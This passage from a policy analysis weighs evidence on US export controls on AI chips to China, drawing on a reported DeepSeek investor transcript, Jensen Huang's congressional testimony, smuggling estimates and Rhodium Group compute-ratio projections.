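Several defenders of the controls had made this case before the leak. In Senate committee testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, David Feith said compute was likely to decide the competition and that Huawei was falling further behind, largely because of the controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei couldn't catch Nvidia. According to a Council on Foreign Relations paper, three million H200s would give China more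 computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The paper called Huawei "evidence that the controls are working" because the company fell so far short of demand.

Tang and Tran (2026) also concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that selling H200s would help Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute in the short term. Liang told his investors he would use any chips he could get in much the same way.

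### Evidence that they backfire

The other side can also quote Liang, who thinks Chinese chips have a chance only because companies can't get Nvidia's, and says he is buying Huawei's mainly to help improve its software. Two people told The Information that Liang had described training on domestic chips as a major priority (*DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*). He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter.

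A customer like DeepSeek brings Huawei money and also helps improve its software. DeepSeek's engineers find faults, fix many of them, and publish the results, which makes it easier for the next Chinese company to switch to Huawei. Washington can't undo that work by allowing Nvidia to sell to China again.

Critics of the export controls had been predicting something like this for years. In January 2025, Brookings saw DeepSeek's models as a stark illustration of the controls' limits because the company had needed so little computing power. Liang's remark that DeepSeek fits its models to the chips it has lends this view some support. ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute in Washington, put more weight on lost sales. Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion loss from restrictions on the H20 alone, and chip companies need foreign revenue to pay for the next generation of products. The Cipher Brief,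 a national security publication, acknowledged that the controls had given the United States more time but argued that they had also helped to create a separate Chinese industry, independent of the West.

Jensen Huang put the argument to Congress in December 2026, just after returning as Nvidia's chief executive. He had lost the job over an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating for supplying Chinese customers with American compute. He delivered an opening statement to House lawmakers behind closed doors on 1 December, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

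According to ChinaTechNews (2026), Huang argued in the statement that American AI companies can sell more easily to countries that build on American chips, and that setting the world's standard gives Washington influence over who gets the best technology. He said Huawei would get a protected home market if American suppliers had to leave China. It could grow there, develop rival standards and then export them, as he said had happened with 5G mobile networks. He accepted that some sales should not go ahead and that Americans should have first access to the best chips. His phrase for these limits, quoted in the headline *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026), was more careful than some of his earlier remarks.

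Liang supports the part about a protected market almost exactly, but he contradicts what Huang was saying in the month of the investor meeting. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* quotes Huang as saying that the Chinese don't need Nvidia's chips because they already have enough. Huang was partly talking about national security, and the Chinese army may well have enough chips. But Liang plainly did not, since he would have spent everything he had raised on Nvidia cards.

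The transcript also weakens the claim that the controls are the reason Nvidia is losing its hold on China. Two of the causes Liang names, AI-written code and TileLang, would weaken CUDA even if Nvidia could sell freely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of the controls, points out that Beijing itself is trying to give up American chips. Private laboratories would probably buy more from Nvidia if the United States allowed it, but Beijing might not let them become as dependent on it as Huang hopes.

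### Who actually cites Liang

Those who cite the transcript directly are mostly analysts and journalists, such as Trivium China, ChinaTalk and Li, and they use it to explain China's position more than to campaign for a policy. Feith, McGuire and the others who wrote before July couldn't have used the transcript, but they did have Liang's complaint about chip bans from his 2024 interview.

The December arguments were general too. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, opened the hearing by demanding an end to smuggling and to Chinese developers' use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. His statement mentions neither Liang nor DeepSeek (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). ChinaTechNews' long summary of Huang's statement doesn't mention Liang either. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's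 senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

There are ordinary reasons to leave Liang out, since DeepSeek has never confirmed the text of his remarks and each side would have to explain away half of what he says.

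### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that DeepSeek was short of chips in May 2026, but they disagree about how long the shortage will last. Liang guesses that it will be over within five years. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts the opposite, because demand for compute in China is growing faster than supply. Prices would be better evidence than the number of chips China makes, since a shortage can worsen even if output doubles. If renting a given amount of computing power still costs much more in China than elsewhere in 2028, the shortage is real. If DeepSeek lists its shares, it will also have to publish its accounts, which should show whether it has managed to buy machines with its cash.

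Whether Huawei can produce more depends largely on fast memory, which SemiAnalysis had already identified as the bottleneck in September 2025. Industry promises are weak evidence. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping at a meeting in February 2025 that his worries about chips had eased and that more than 2,000 companies were working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Liang attended the meeting, and fifteen months later he still expected the shortage to last through that year. Engineers could learn much more by taking apart Huawei's newest cards from many batches each year to see who made the memory. If Chinese memory replaces the foreign stockpile without a drop in output, the optimists are probably right.

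To estimate how much this matters, Rhodium Group projects the 2030 ratio between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
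| Strict: no smuggling, no unlicensed remote access, no H200 licences | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls more than triple the American advantage if Chinese output grows slowly whatever Washington does, but they add much less if it grows quickly either way. Huang, however, argues that strict controls *cause* Huawei to grow quickly. If he is right, the choice is between a looser policy with slow growth and a strict policy with fast growth, and the American advantage is 5 to 1 under both. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the controls speed up Chinese factories or only make Chinese companies want more from them. Liang's remarks are good evidence that the controls increase demand for Huawei's cards. He says the factories already can't meet that demand, so extra orders may not lead to many extra chips for some years.

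Leaks of chips into China are harder to measure, though nobody at the hearing denied them. Huang told Scott that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At two kilowatts a card, that is about 750,000 cards. Even if they were all as old as the H100, their combined computing power would come close to that of all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

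Part of their evidence comes from customs records. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Chinese officials record where a machine was made, while Taiwanese officials record where it was first shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The machines coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. The price is good evidence that they are AI hardware, but not that any particular shipment was illegal, since some could be licensed H200 systems.

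If 750,000 cards got through, it is unclear why Liang had difficulty buying them, since DeepSeek's 20,000 H-equivalents would be less than 3 percent of that number. Bigger companies may have taken most of the supply, or sellers may have wanted more than the "certain premium" he was willing to pay. The estimate could also be too high.

Rhodium Group expects that closing all three channels (smuggling, remote access and H200 sales) would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. Chinese companies would have to lose about half of their computing power for that to happen. The channels' importance can be tested, because the November rule has closed part of one. If the expensive machines stop arriving from Southeast Asia and Chinese laboratories then delay their next models, the channels were important. Inspectors could get a more direct answer by checking whether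 Nvidia's customers abroad still have the chips they bought.

The last disagreement is about how much a lead of several months matters. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about reaching advanced AI first and only incidentally about chips. If progress is steady, a seven-month lead means China gets each new ability seven months later, which is useful to the United States but hardly decisive. The lead matters far more if AI starts to do the research that improves AI. Suppose such AI doubles the speed of American laboratories, and Chinese laboratories don't yet have it. After another seven months, the Americans will have made 14 months' progress at the old rate and the Chinese seven, so the gap will have grown from seven months' worth of progress to 14.

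Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls take that possibility very seriously. Rhodium Group describes a further step in their argument, that the United States can risk slowing its own development for the sake of safety only if China has to slow down too. Huang treats AI-driven research as one more stage in normal progress. Liang's view is in between. According to ChinaTalk, he expects AI research to become "self-iterating" and then solve problems such as robotics, but he doesn't seem to think coming second would be fatal.

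Benchmarks could help decide between Anthropic's view and Huang's if researchers follow them for long enough. The results would support Anthropic if the gap keeps growing as American laboratories automate their research while the ratio of chips stays about the same, and Huang if the gap stays near seven months. They would not show whether a government had used the extra months well.

### What a founder tells his investors

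Liang was speaking to investors, so he had reasons to say that he needed money. A chip shortage also let him explain why DeepSeek is behind without blaming its staff, its slow start in data or his own long refusal to raise capital, and it is a problem that investors' money can help to solve.

He also had reasons to sound confident. Investors were unlikely to pay a high price for a company that could never get enough chips, so he needed to present the shortage as serious but temporary, as he did. His own fortune more than doubled with the first round, to $36 billion by the estimate that Fan and Li cite. DeepSeek also depends on Huawei for cards and engineering help, so he was unlikely to criticize its products in front of a large audience.

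Liang was under less pressure to win over investors than it looks, though. DeepSeek had already vetted most of them, and The Low Down reported that the round was fully subscribed. Liang was supplying 40 percent of the money himself, so any exaggeration would have been partly at his own expense. He also expected the meeting to stay private, so he was not trying to influence American policy. He had less to gain from foreign opinion of the controls than Huang, who was speaking to Congress with Nvidia's Chinese sales at stake, or Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek.

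Liang's statements that didn't help him deserve the most trust. He said that the money would be hard to spend and that DeepSeek couldn't count on Huawei's cards for much larger training runs in 2026, which a salesman would have left out. His claims that compute explains every difference with the United States and that doubts about Chinese software would be gone within a year both suited him, so they need other evidence. The code DeepSeek has since released gives some support to the second claim.

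Liang's account, even if honest, is limited evidence about the export controls. In written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Gregory Allen asked what China might have built if Washington had never blocked the chips (Allen, 2025). Liang can't answer that for China, and he can only guess at it for DeepSeek. He blames low investment as well as restricted supply, and he doesn't say how many more cards he would have bought without the controls in 2024, when he was still turning away outside investors.
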